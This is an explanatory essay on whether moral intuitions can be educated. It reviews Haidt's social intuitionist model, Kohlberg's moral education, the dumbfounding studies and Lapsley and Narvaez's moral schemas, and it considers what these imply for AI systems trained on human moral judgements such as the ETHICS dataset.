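# Can moral intuitions be educated, and what follows for machines that learn values from human judgements?

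## What educating a moral intuition would mean, and how machines learn from moral judgements

A moral intuition is a quick, automatic sense that something is right or wrong, formed without conscious reasoning. For example, someone who sees a man kick a dog immediately feels that the kick is wrong. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how far teaching and reflection can improve such reactions. On a hopeful view, reasons that a person once had to think through slowly can become part of the quick reaction. On a gloomier view, the reaction stays much as upbringing and temperament made it, and an educated person learns at most to set it aside. The dispute also matters in practice because researchers train computer systems on people's moral verdicts, many of which start as intuitions. If education can change those intuitions, it can also change what the systems learn.

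### Intuition, judgement and considered judgement

Suppose a student, Ruth, grew up in a family that ate meat most evenings. She takes a course on animal ethics, where she reads about how farms raise cattle and why some philosophers object. A week after the course ends, a friend cooks her a steak.

Ruth's intuition is whatever strikes her in the first second, whether a flicker of unease or a sense that this is a perfectly good dinner. Her moral judgement is the verdict she gives or holds, such as what she would answer if the friend asked whether it is wrong to eat the steak. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, defined a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", with a feeling of good or bad attached and no awareness of having weighed any evidence. That definition does not separate the reaction from the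 verdict, which is harmless when the two agree. But we need both terms to describe Ruth if she feels no unease and still answers that eating the steak is wrong.

A considered judgement is the verdict a person holds after reflecting on a case with adequate information and time. The political philosopher John Rawls gave the term its usual meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out his conditions. The person should be able to reach the right decision (reasonably well informed, for example), be in circumstances that allow it (not scared or upset), and want to reach it, with nothing to gain or lose by the answer. At the table, Ruth fails to meet at least the last condition, because she is hungry and the friend who cooked is watching her. Her answer the following afternoon is a better candidate for a considered judgement. It could still be wrong, since,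 as the entry points out, someone can meet all of Rawls's conditions, feel confident, and be grossly mistaken. It could also be the same as her first reaction, because a judgement counts as considered if she holds it under the right conditions, even if reflection hasn't changed it.

### Automatic and controlled processes

Psychologists commonly trace intuition and reasoning to two kinds of mental process. An automatic process is fast and happens without effort or intention, and only its result reaches awareness. A controlled process is slow and takes attention, and the person can direct it and follow at least some of its steps. Adults read the word "exit" on a door automatically, but they need a controlled process to multiply 38 by 7. Haidt places moral intuition on the automatic side and moral reasoning on the controlled side. He warns against treating this as a contrast between emotion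 and thought, because he counts both intuition and reasoning as forms of cognition.

A child learning to read sounds out the letters one at a time, but after enough practice the adult cannot help reading the word. This process, by which a repeated response becomes automatic, is called habituation. In *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer (2017) argues that much the same is true in ethics, where moral judgements draw on automatic responses that reasoning helped to form, maintain and correct. Whether moral reactions do behave like reading is an empirical question that is harder to test than it may seem.

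### Four explanations of a changed answer

Suppose that before the course Ruth would have said eating the steak was fine, and she now says it is wrong. Anyone can observe that her answer changed, but at least four different things could explain why.

Her intuition may have changed. If so, the steak now looks wrong to her before she recalls any of the reading, and it would look wrong even if she were tired or distracted.

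She may instead have overridden her intuition, judging against it without changing it. The steak still looks like a good dinner to her, but she declines it because she remembers the argument. Haidt allows for this and calls it a "dual attitude", in which a person voices the reasoned judgement but still holds the intuitive one. He expected people to override an intuition by reasoning only rarely, mostly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare.

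Alexander (2017), reviewing Sauer's book *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* under the same title, compares overriding an intuition with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, pointing outwards on one and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. A person who measures them stops believing that they differ, but they still look different. He also compares it with the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens another door with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. Many people learn to give that answer while still feeling that the odds must be even. Alexander raises the same doubt about moral cases, where people who give a new verdict after hearing an argument may have changed their minds without changing their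 intuitions.

A third explanation is that Ruth learned a new fact about the case. She has always reacted badly to cruelty, but until the course she did not know how the animal had lived. Even her immediate reaction to this steak may now be different, although she responds to suffering just as she did before. If the friend explains that the meat was grown from cells in a laboratory and no animal suffered for it, and Ruth's objection disappears, then the course probably changed what she believed about the dinner rather than her response to suffering.

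Finally, Ruth's answer may have changed by chance. If she is close to undecided, she might say "fine" on Monday and "wrong" on Thursday without taking a course in between. Researchers call this response instability, and two answers from one person are not enough to distinguish it from a real change in her moral view.

Philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, have taught something close to Ruth's course and measured changes in students' views and food purchases. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) followed 730 students who read an article by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it in 50-minute meetings. Rachels argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. Among students who answered questionnaires both before and after, agreement that eating factory-farmed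 meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Campus food receipts for 113 of the students showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it stayed close to 30% among 226 students outside the classes.

Random changes in students' answers do not easily explain these figures. The average answer was near the midpoint of a seven-point scale both times, so some students may well have switched between disagreeing and agreeing for no particular reason. But about as many should have switched in each direction, which should not produce a rise of 17 percentage points. It also seems that not just any ethics teaching would have had the same effect. An earlier experiment, reported in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), gave a control group material on charitable giving instead. Afterwards, 29% of that group agreed with the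 statement about meat, compared with 43% of the students who had studied meat ethics.

The results do much less to separate the other three explanations. Rachels's article combines facts about farms with a moral argument, so a student who changed her answer could have been responding to either. Students were free to stop and reason while filling in the questionnaire, so a student who overrode her intuition would give the same answer as one whose intuition had changed. Receipts are closer to daily life, but a person can turn down a burger that still looks delicious. Among the students who agreed after the course that eating such meat is unethical, 20% of purchases still contained meat, compared with 26% among those who did not agree. A gap this small would fit override, with the old response still influencing what students buy, but it would fit equally well if students now felt uneasy at the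 counter and ordered the burger anyway.

### What "educated" adds to "changed"

What Sauer calls ex ante education happens before a person meets a case, and shapes the conditions under which an intuition will arise. Ruth's course may have educated her in this way before the dinner. Ex post education is reflection on an intuition that has already arisen, alone or in conversation, so that later intuitions differ. This might happen if Ruth went home puzzled by how little the steak had bothered her and talked it over with someone.

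Both descriptions use the word "education", which implies more than a changed response. If Ruth had never taken the course, and had instead watched months of advertisements pairing pictures of steak with pictures of rotting flesh, she might well have come to flinch at the sight of a steak. She would probably have flinched at a soya imitation too, and felt nothing about a neat chicken breast from the worst farm in the country. Propaganda can work like this, changing a person's automatic reactions as effectively as any course can.

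An educated intuition is an automatic moral response that reasons have formed, maintained or corrected. If Ruth's unease is educated and her reason is the suffering of animals, then her unease should depend on whether animals suffered. She should feel it in cases the course never mentioned, such as eggs from caged hens, and it should weaken, perhaps with some delay, if she learns that a particular animal lived well and died without pain. An observer would have to know how the unease arose, or see how it responds when the reasons change, because a single reaction to a steak can't show whether it is educated. Even a response that passes these tests can be mistaken if the reasons behind it are bad.

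In a classroom, reasons and other influences arrive together. Schwitzgebel and colleagues showed about half of their students an eleven-minute film with graphic footage from factory farms. Vivid footage can give viewers a relevant reason if it shows truthfully what happens to the animals, though it might also influence them in the way the advertisements do. The film made no detectable difference to opinions. Agreement afterwards was 51% among students who saw the film and 56% among those who had only the reading and discussion. The effect on purchases was less clear. Meat fell from 30% to 21% of purchases in the film group and from 30% to 25% in the other group, but the samples were too small to conclude much from the difference.

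The teachers' own habits are more troubling for anyone who hopes that argument alone changed students' views. Students whose teaching assistant mentioned being vegetarian agreed more with the case against meat than students whose assistant mentioned eating it (an average of +0.32 against −0.19, on a scale from −3 to +3). A teaching assistant's diet is not evidence about the ethics of farming. But students of the meat-eaters also moved towards the article's conclusion, so deference to a vegetarian teacher cannot fully explain the change. Probably both the argument and the teacher's example had some effect, but the experiment was not designed to measure how much each contributed.

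### How a system learns from judgements

Value learning means using human behaviour or judgements to infer what an AI system should aim for. An early and fairly simple case is *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples.

For one part of the dataset, workers on an online marketplace for small paid tasks wrote short first-person stories in which the narrator either does or does not do something clearly wrong. Other workers then relabelled the stories, and the researchers removed those whose labels disagreed too much. For another part, workers wrote pairs of situations and ranked the situations in each pair by how pleasant they would be for the person in them.

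The researchers then train a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The model takes in a story and predicts its label. When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next one closer, and it repeats this over thousands of stories. The labels are the training signal, the data used to correct the model. With comparisons, the model gives each situation a score, and training raises the score of the one people preferred. The researchers then test the model on stories that were not used in training. If training has worked, the model predicts what the workers would have said.

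The last step is to use those predictions to steer another system. Hendrycks and colleagues built their dataset mainly to measure what language models know about ordinary morality, and they proposed steering chatbots, or agents that learn by trial and error, as a later use. Engineers call a model used this way a reward model. It scores the answers or actions that the second system produces, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The method is attractive because nobody has to look at each answer, but that also means any flaw in the original labels can pass into a system whose outputs the labellers never saw.

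Suppose Ruth is one of the workers, and she reads a story in which the narrator eats a steak at a friend's house. Before the course she labels it "not wrong", and after the course "wrong". The model receives one label or the other, with no record of which of the four explanations applies, although they call for different treatment. If she wavered by chance, it makes sense to ask her several times, or to ask more people. If she learned a fact, the system may need that fact more than a new value. If she overrode her intuition, she will keep labelling the same story differently depending on whether she is hurried.

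Dropping the stories on which workers disagree removes much of the noise, and Hendrycks and colleagues also avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. The filter would probably also remove any question that splits people as evenly as factory-farmed meat split the Riverside students, before the course or after it, so the model would learn nothing about it. But the filter would not remove an intuition that nearly everyone shares, even if nearly everyone would give it up on reflection. If all the workers had grown up as Ruth did and none had taken the course, they would agree almost perfectly on "not wrong", and that label would pass the filter.

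Philosophers face a similar choice when they decide which judgements a moral theory should start from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls admitted only considered judgements, while David Lewis started from whatever opinions people hold. Neither had to get the starting point exactly right, because both expected the person to keep revising. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points". A model fitted to a set of labels learns the judgements workers gave on the day, without any later revisions. Ruth may give one answer about a steak at the table, another the next afternoon and a third after another year of reading. If her answers can be revised, it is unclear which of them are her values, and someone has to decide which the system should learn.

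## From teaching moral reasoning to doubting that it matters, 1958 to 2003

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg believed that people grow morally by learning to reason better. He began with interviews for his 1958 doctoral thesis, and over the next two decades he and his followers turned the theory into a way of teaching. Students who took the lessons improved at the reasoning his tests measured. But in 2001 Haidt argued that such reasoning seldom produces moral judgements. If he was right, students could get much better at defending their judgements without any change in their intuitions.

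### Kohlberg's three levels

Kohlberg told people about a dilemma, then asked what the person in it should do and why. In the best-known one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop to steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg was less interested in the verdict than in the reason for it. One boy might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison, and another that he should because his wife's family would punish him for letting her die. They disagree about the theft, but both are thinking only of what will happen to Heinz, so Kohlberg would have scored them alike.

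Kohlberg sorted reasons into three levels, each with two stages. At the preconventional level, people judge an act by the rewards and punishments it brings them. At the conventional level, they appeal to what others approve of, and later to the laws and duties that hold a society together. At the postconventional level, they appeal to principles such as justice or individual rights, which they can also use to criticise those laws. Kohlberg thought children move up because they become able to take other people's perspectives. Once a child can see the theft as the wife and the druggist would, the risk of prison no longer seems enough to settle whether the husband should steal.

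Emotion had a minor part in this account. Kohlberg accepted that feelings enter into moral decisions, but in a passage Haidt quotes he insisted that "the moral force in personality is cognitive". He also took moral reasoning to be a conscious process that uses ordinary moral language, and he was not trying to explain or teach quick reactions.

### What discussing dilemmas achieved

If children develop morally by meeting other points of view, a teacher should be able to speed up that development. In a typical lesson, the teacher described a dilemma with no obvious answer, had the students argue about it, and drew their attention to arguments one stage above their own. Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt tried this in several classes. Blatt and Kohlberg (1975), in *The Effects of Classroom Moral Discussion upon Children's Level of Moral Judgment*, reported average gains of roughly a third of a stage,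 which were still visible a year later.

Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma's *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985) pooled 55 studies of moral education, all of which used the Defining Issues Test. People taking the test read a dilemma and rank a list of considerations by importance, and they score higher if they put principled considerations near the top. Programmes of dilemma discussion raised scores by 0.41 of a standard deviation on average. A gain of that size would bring a student who began in the middle of the group about level with one who began at the 66th percentile. Ordinary courses in the humanities and social studies raised scores by only 0.09 of a standard deviation.

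Discussing dilemmas had a modest effect on test scores, but neither test measured quick reactions. Kohlberg's interview measured the reasons people gave when they had time to think, and the questionnaire measured how they ranked reasons written by someone else. Ruth could have improved on both without changing her immediate sense that a steak was a perfectly good dinner.

Some evidence also suggests that the reasons children state are not the ones that move them. In Kohlberg's interviews, young children often explained that an act is wrong because it leads to punishment. If they judged by that rule, they would think hitting is fine when nobody gets punished. But Haidt cites work by the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that young children call hitting and hair-pulling wrong whether or not anyone is punished. In Haidt's view, a child who mentions punishment is repeating a reason she has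 heard from adults, and the interviewer mistakes it for the source of her judgment.

Haidt also doubted that high scorers behave much better. Scores on Kohlberg's interview correlated with IQ at between 0.30 and 0.50, so the test partly measured intelligence. High scorers were less likely to be delinquent, but two studies of people who had devoted themselves to helping others found that they scored no higher on Kohlberg's measures than anyone else. These correlations can't rule out that teaching someone to reason would change how she acts, but they make it risky to treat a higher score as a sign of moral improvement in general.

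### The social intuitionist model

Haidt called his alternative the social intuitionist model. "Intuitionist" refers to his claim that quick intuitions cause most moral judgements, and "social" to his claim that those judgements change mainly through other people's influence. The model has six links, his term for the ways intuitions, reasoning and other people affect a judgement. To see how they fit together, suppose that Ruth tells Sam, the friend who cooked the steak, that eating it is wrong.

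Sam looks at the steak and it seems fine to him. Haidt calls this step from intuition to verdict the intuitive judgement link. The most direct evidence he offers is an experiment he ran with Thalia Wheatley. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust on reading a certain word, "take" for some and "often" for others. The participants judged six mildly disgusting stories, and condemned the characters more severely when a story contained their word. The extra disgust made the acts seem worse, although the word had nothing to do with what the characters had done.

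When Ruth asks Sam why he thinks the steak is fine, he looks for arguments. He says that people have always eaten meat, and that the cow would never have lived if they didn't. This is the post hoc reasoning link, so called because the reasoning comes after the verdict. Haidt compares a person in Sam's position to a lawyer defending a client. Sam's arguments might still be the considerations that formed his reaction years ago. Or he might be confabulating, which means presenting reasons that played no part in his verdict as if they had produced it.

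People certainly confabulate about other things. In the 1960s, researchers gave volunteers a dummy pill and told them it would cause the same symptoms as electric shock. These volunteers then tolerated four times as much shock as those without the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Only a quarter of them said they had thought about the pill. One suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

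Sam and Ruth may influence each other by argument, through what Haidt calls the reasoned persuasion link. He thinks arguments succeed by prompting a new feeling in the listener, not by force of logic. If Ruth describes the shed where the animal lived and Sam winces, her reasoning has changed how he feels about the steak. Sam may also change his mind simply because he likes Ruth and can see that she disapproves, which is the social persuasion link. Haidt notes that such influence often alters what people privately think as well as what they say. Social persuasion would help explain the apparent influence of the vegetarian teaching assistants at Riverside.

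Haidt adds two links for people thinking on their own, and expects both to be uncommon. One is reasoned judgement, in which Sam overrides his intuition by argument. The other is private reflection, in which he imagines the farm from the animal's side and a new intuition arises to compete with the old one. He may then go with whichever is stronger, or choose between them by applying a principle. Only private reflection gives Sam a new intuition without anyone else's help. Kohlberg had put this kind of perspective-taking at the centre of moral growth, but Haidt thought few people apart from philosophers do much of it alone.

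Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative for others to test and did not claim to have proved it. Most of his evidence came from research on attitudes, persuasion and self-explanation. The philosopher Steve Clarke, in *SIM and the city*, similarly found the case against the rationalists plausible but not yet decisive.

Haidt thought that evolution partly builds our intuitions into us, and that a culture then strengthens some and lets others fade. Children absorb most of this by taking part in what people around them do, with little explicit teaching. He cites a study by Yasuko Minoura of Japanese children whose fathers' jobs took the family to California for a few years. Those who lived there between the ages of about 9 and 15 came to feel American ways of treating friends as natural. Those who arrived later could state the same norms but never came to feel that they were obviously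 right. These norms concern friendship more than ethics, but the older children show that teaching that reached only the reasoning might leave people knowing a rule without having the intuition.

### Moral dumbfounding

The best-known evidence for Haidt's view involves a story about Julie and Mark, college-age siblings who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, decide not to do it again and feel closer afterwards. The story is meant to leave readers who condemn them unable to point to any harm.

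Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, described interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia. The interviewer asked whether what Julie and Mark did was OK, noted the student's reasons, and then argued against them. The interviewer reminded students who mentioned inbreeding that Julie and Mark had used contraception, and told those who mentioned emotional damage that the story ruled it out. Students then rated how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how far they had relied on a gut feeling. In another task, which involved no story, the interviewer offered students two dollars to sign a paper selling their souls, with a note at the bottom that it was not a binding contract.

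At the start, 20% of the students said that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and by the end 32% did. The rest continued to condemn it, and many eventually said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Moral dumbfounding means holding to a moral verdict while admitting that one can give no reason for it. To Haidt, it suggested that the students' reasons had never supported their verdict, since they kept the verdict after those reasons were refuted.

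The evidence for this famous result was thin. The study was a Lund University departmental report rather than a journal article, and Cillian McHugh observes in his doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), that it was the only direct evidence for dumbfounding. When McHugh and his colleagues looked for dumbfounding again, they found people who admitted to having no reasons but kept their verdicts, so the behaviour seems to be real, though it is harder to establish how to interpret it.

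Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students hadn't believed the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would come of it.

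They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. After the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur, these students withdrew most of their reasons, but none changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. They appeared dumbfounded, but when the interviewer then asked what they actually believed, all 21 still expected the siblings or people close to them to suffer. Most of those who had to explain the contradiction said they had felt under pressure or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

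In a final study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reasons for their judgement. Of 53 students, only 14 both believed the story's claims that the act was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if someone gets hurt. Four of the 14 had nonetheless condemned the siblings. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one of the 53 students fully dumbfounded.

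This seems like good evidence that most people who appear dumbfounded have something in mind that they could offer as a reason, but weaker evidence that the reason produced the verdict. Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that people who see a wrong tend to quickly infer a harm, so a student may sincerely expect the siblings to suffer because she has already condemned them. Their count also depends on what qualifies as a reason. They treat "incest is wrong in itself" as a moral principle from which the verdict follows, while Haidt would probably say it just restates the verdict. Only three people without supporting reasons genuinely condemned the siblings, so the final study is little evidence of how such people usually respond.

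Even a clear case of dumbfounding would not show that reasoning generally has no effect on moral judgements. The philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff and a co-author object that these responses do not warrant Haidt's conclusions about moral reasoning. Incest is an unusual subject because most people have firm views on it that they have rarely needed to defend. A student who can't explain her verdict on Julie and Mark may still have thought carefully about whether to report a friend for cheating.

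### Pizarro and Bloom's reply

Haidt took his inspiration from David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. But Hume did not think we should trust whatever we feel first. Mackenzie (2010) points out in *Emotions reflection and moral agency* that Hume compared moral feeling to eyesight. We learn to allow for common illusions when we judge what we see, and reflection similarly corrects our first feelings about people and acts. The comparison leaves open whether the feeling itself improves or persists, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does when two lines still look unequal after we learn they are the same length.

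Two years after Haidt's article, the Yale psychologists Pizarro and Bloom argued in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions* (2003) that moral feelings themselves often change. They accept that intuitions are fast and automatic, that some evolved, and that people often can't say why they feel as they do. But they object that Haidt looked for reasoning mainly in the moments after an intuition arises. A person may have reasoned earlier, and that reasoning may have determined which intuition she has now.

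One way this happens is through appraisal, meaning how a person understands a situation. A lecturer is angry that a student missed an exam, then hears that there was a death in the student's family, and her anger turns to sympathy without her having to suppress it. Pizarro and Bloom also cite an experiment in which people watched films of factory accidents. Researchers told some viewers to take a detached, analytical attitude and told others only what the films contained. The first group sweated less, a sign of lower distress.

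The lecturer has learned a fact, but she may respond to bereavement just as she always did. In the film experiment, by contrast, everyone saw the same accidents, so how they thought about the films apparently changed their reactions, and not only what they said about them. The experiment doesn't show whether the change would last beyond the session. It isn't obviously an improvement either, since people who feel less distress at an injury may also be slower to help.

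The other way is to choose what to be exposed to. Someone on a diet avoids the ice cream aisle because she knows how she will react there, and Pizarro and Bloom think that people manage their moral reactions similarly. They cite studies of implicit attitudes, which are evaluations that researchers infer from people's fast responses rather than their stated opinions. Students who chose to take a course on racism with an African American professor came to show less negative implicit attitudes towards African Americans. Students who choose such a course may be unusually ready to change, but experimenters got a similar result by showing people examples of admired African Americans.

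These studies come closer than Kohlberg's tests to measuring an intuition, but they don't show that argument changed it, since the students may have been responding to the professor as a person. If a student signed up because she had concluded that her reactions were unfair, her reasoning changed them indirectly, through the course. People can also choose their experiences to avoid a moral demand. In one experiment that Pizarro and Bloom describe, participants who knew they would later have to decide whether to help someone preferred to watch an "objective" film about the person than a moving one.

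Haidt played down private reasoning mainly because he thought people rarely do it. Pizarro and Bloom answer that frequency is a poor guide to importance. A woman might spend one difficult week working out what she thinks about stem cell research, then react to the subject instantly for the rest of her life. Almost all her judgements about it would be automatic, but that week of reasoning would still explain them. If she had forgotten her arguments by the time an interviewer asked for them, she might even seem dumbfounded.

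Pizarro and Bloom argue well that private reasoning could matter a great deal, but they offer less evidence that it does. They mention children who become vegetarian in families that eat meat, and people who sheltered Jews in Nazi Germany. These people clearly did not get their moral judgements from everyone around them. They may have reached them by reasoning, or they may have reacted unusually strongly to suffering and found the arguments later.

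### What the two sides agreed on about education

Haidt replied the same year in a two-page paper, *The Emotional Dog Does Learn New Tricks*. As the title suggests, he did not need to deny that intuitions can learn, and Pizarro and Bloom had themselves granted that his model did not exclude the processes they described. The two sides disagreed about how much of moral life depends on those processes. In his notes in *Research and Publications by Jonathan Haidt*, Haidt still holds that people reason mainly to prepare for dealing with others, and that we are "just not very good at thinking open-mindedly about moral issues". The psychologist Cordelia Fine later sided with his critics on this point, arguing in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that private reasoning may matter more than he allows.

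He conceded less to Herbert Saltzstein and Tziporah Kasachkoff, who criticised the model in 2004. Haidt's reply, *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, lists three of their charges: that he left no role for reasoning, reduced social influence to compliance, and ignored how children develop. He seems right that all three were aimed at a simpler model than his. His 2001 article describes reasoning that changes other people's intuitions and social influence that changes private opinion, and it discusses childhood at length. He agreed that two real disputes remained, over the scope and nature of moral reasoning and over whether moral knowledge starts from innate ideas or from learning and reasoning.

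Haidt's views on schools were closer to Kohlberg's than one might expect. He had little hope for lessons in moral reasoning, because students who learn thinking skills in class seldom use them elsewhere, and he expected heated moral subjects to make this worse. (Researchers have since tested university ethics courses more directly.) But he admired the "just community" schools that Kohlberg set up in the 1970s. Students made and enforced the rules, and teachers had one vote each, like everyone else. At meetings they all sat in a circle on the floor and used first names. Haidt expected that years of living this way and constantly discussing what was fair would gradually tune students' intuitions about justice and make them quicker to see a problem from several sides. He also advised adults to discuss moral questions with people they respect for their wisdom and open-mindedness, because these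 conversations might trigger intuitions they would not have had alone.

Pizarro and Bloom could accept all of this, and would add that a person can seek out such a school or such friends because she has reasoned that her reactions need work. By 2003, both sides thought that experience before a case and conversation after it can change a moral intuition. Neither had explained in much detail how practised reasoning becomes a quick reaction. Lapsley and Narvaez soon tried to explain this process with the idea of moral schemas, and Sauer later used it to reconcile Kohlberg with Haidt. Neither side cited a study that measured students' quick reactions to new moral cases after they had practised moral reasoning.

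## Lapsley and Narvaez on moral schemas, habit and conversation, 2004 to 2008

From 2004 onwards, the American psychologists Daniel Lapsley and Darcia Narvaez tried to explain how experience forms moral intuitions. They argued that quick moral reactions depend on organised knowledge about social life, that children build this knowledge partly by talking with their parents, and that years of use make it automatic. If so, schools might train moral intuitions much as hospitals train a surgeon's perception. In *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise*, Narvaez and Lapsley (2005) suggested that "the whole point of moral education is to educate moral intuitions", so that people do not have to deliberate every time they act.

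Lapsley and Narvaez broke with Kohlberg, who counted an act as moral only if the person had made an explicit moral judgement and acted on it. In *Moral Psychology at the Crossroads* (2005), they objected that people do most things without deliberating, so his rule would exclude most of everyday life from morality. They were impressed by Anne Colby and William Damon's interviews with people who had made extraordinary moral commitments. Most of these people reasoned at Kohlberg's conventional level. They said they "just knew" what to do, and few described agonising over it.

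### From conversation to habit

Suppose that Ruth, aged four, pushes her younger sister off a chair. Ruth has been through bath and bedtime so often that she already has a general idea of the order of events and of what each person does. Lacewing's *Expert moral intuition and its development*, a philosopher's guide to the dispute between Haidt and Narvaez, describes these general representations of repeated events as a child's first schemas.

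That evening Ruth's father asks, "What happened when you pushed your sister?" Left to herself, Ruth might remember only that she wanted the chair and that somebody shouted. Her father asks who was sitting there first, why her sister cried and what Ruth did to cheer her up. Through his questions, she comes to remember that she hurt her sister by pushing her and then put it right.

After many such talks, Ruth's memories share a pattern, and from it she forms a script, a set of expectations about how a kind of situation unfolds and what she should do in it. Her script is that when someone is crying because of her, she should stop and make up for it. The memories also become part of how she sees herself, especially if her parents often tell her that she is honest and helpful. At first she needs reminding to follow the script, but with frequent use it becomes automatic, and eventually the look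 on her sister's face is enough to prompt it.

In Sauer's terms, the conversation is ex post education about the push and ex ante education for the next quarrel. Ruth's father tells her which features of the event matter and gives reasons that she can later apply to other children. Repetition alone might not teach her this, because she could push her sister fifty times and learn only that pushing gets her the chair. Her father also lets her see that he disapproves, so the talk mixes reasoned persuasion with the social persuasion that Haidt emphasised.

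### How a schema affects what a person notices

A moral schema is an organised body of knowledge about moral situations that directs what a person notices and how they interpret it. People may have a schema without using it on a given occasion. Psychologists call a schema accessible if it becomes active easily, either because something has recently brought it to mind or because the person uses it often. Accessibility that comes from frequent use is lasting and is called chronic. Narvaez and Lapsley discuss schools that put up posters naming a "virtue of the month". They report doubts that this builds character, but suggest that a poster saying "honesty" might make the idea more accessible for a while.

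Lapsley and Narvaez proposed that a person of good character is someone whose moral schemas are chronically accessible. People could differ in which schemas are most accessible to them, so one person might readily notice unfairness and another a need for help, while a third might mostly notice status or money.

One of the stories Narvaez uses in her experiments shows what difference this could make. Leroy, a 57-year-old carpenter, has trained for four months for a marathon he has a good chance of winning. On the morning of the race, his cousin Thomas rings to say that his father-in-law has had a heart attack and he must drive the family to a hospital in another town. He asks Leroy to watch the grocery shop, because a lorry is bringing the week's produce and Leroy is the only person he trusts with the shop. Leroy is sympathetic, but says he has other plans and goes to run the race.

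Imagine that Ruth and her friend Sam both read this. Ruth has a highly accessible schema about family and helping. As soon as the phone rings, she expects Leroy to help, and the details she remembers are the hospital and that Thomas has nobody else to ask. When Leroy hangs up, she is already starting to think of him as disloyal. Sam thinks more readily about effort and achievement. He notices the four months of training, wonders if the call will make Leroy late, and reads on to find out whether he wins. Nobody has asked either of them whether Leroy did wrong. If asked, Sam might well agree with Ruth, but the question has not occurred to him.

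Narvaez and Lapsley think this also helps explain why moral convictions feel so certain. Ruth is not aware of having interpreted anything, so Leroy's disloyalty seems to her a plain feature of the story. She may be wrong, because a man who has trained for months might reasonably decline to give up his race to mind a shop, and someone quick to see disloyalty could miss that. A highly accessible schema makes a person more likely to ask a moral question, but not necessarily better at answering it.

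### The 2006 experiments

Narvaez, Lapsley and colleagues (2006), in *Moral chronicity and social information processing*, tested whether people differ in this way. They asked 254 psychology students to list the traits of someone they liked, someone they disliked, someone they sought out, someone they avoided and someone they often met. They assumed that the traits a person writes down first come to mind most readily, and took six early answers from each student. They classed students as "moral chronics" if three of the six were typical of good moral character, such as "honest" or "kind", and as non-chronics if none were. This gave them 61 moral chronics and 77 non-chronics to compare.

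The students then saw twenty sentences for five seconds each. One was "The accountant assists others with no expectation of a reward." The researchers told some students only to memorise the sentences, and others to think first about why the people in them acted as they did. After two minutes of arithmetic, the students tried to recall the sentences with the help of prompts. Some prompts named a trait ("kind") and others related to the person's job ("numbers"). If a student had thought "kind" while reading about the accountant, that word should help her remember the sentence. Psychologists call it a spontaneous trait inference when someone infers a trait without being asked to form an impression.

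Students could score up to 15 points with each type of prompt. Among those who had only been memorising, moral chronics averaged 5.42 with trait prompts and 2.03 with job prompts, while non-chronics averaged 2.17 with trait prompts and 5.29 with job prompts. The two groups' totals are almost identical, so moral chronics didn't have better memories for stories about good people. They seem to have organised the same sentences in memory by character, while the others organised them by occupation.

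Among students who had thought about the reasons for each action, the difference disappeared, and all four averages lay between 3.97 and 4.43. This suggests that the non-chronics already understood kindness and honesty but didn't use the ideas unless something prompted them to. If so, a lesson explaining what kindness is would have taught them nothing new.

In the second experiment, students read stories on a computer, one clause at a time. In some, the main character gave up a plan in order to help a relative. In others, such as Leroy's, the character refused. At several points a string of letters interrupted the story, and the student pressed a key to say whether it was an English word. The word "disloyal" appeared just after Leroy hung up. People recognise a word faster if the idea is already active in their minds, so a quick response would suggest that the reader had been thinking about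 disloyalty. Because some people are faster in general, the researchers subtracted each student's time for a word that only recalled something earlier in the story, such as "marathon".

After stories in which the character refused to help, the 20 moral chronics took 168 milliseconds longer over the moral word than over the comparison word, and the 41 students low in moral chronicity took 428 milliseconds longer. After stories in which the character helped, the delays were 220 milliseconds for the moral chronics and 134 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Narvaez and colleagues had expected moral chronics to be faster after both kinds of story, though more clearly after refusals. They concluded that moral chronics expect people to help and notice when they don't, and that the others think in moral terms mainly when they see someone making a sacrifice.

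This reading is attractive, but the data allow others. A student who thought Leroy was entitled to run his race might have hesitated over "disloyal" because the word clashed with her opinion, not because she had failed to consider the matter. No one asked the students whether Leroy had acted wrongly. The sample was also small, and each student gave only two responses for each kind of story.

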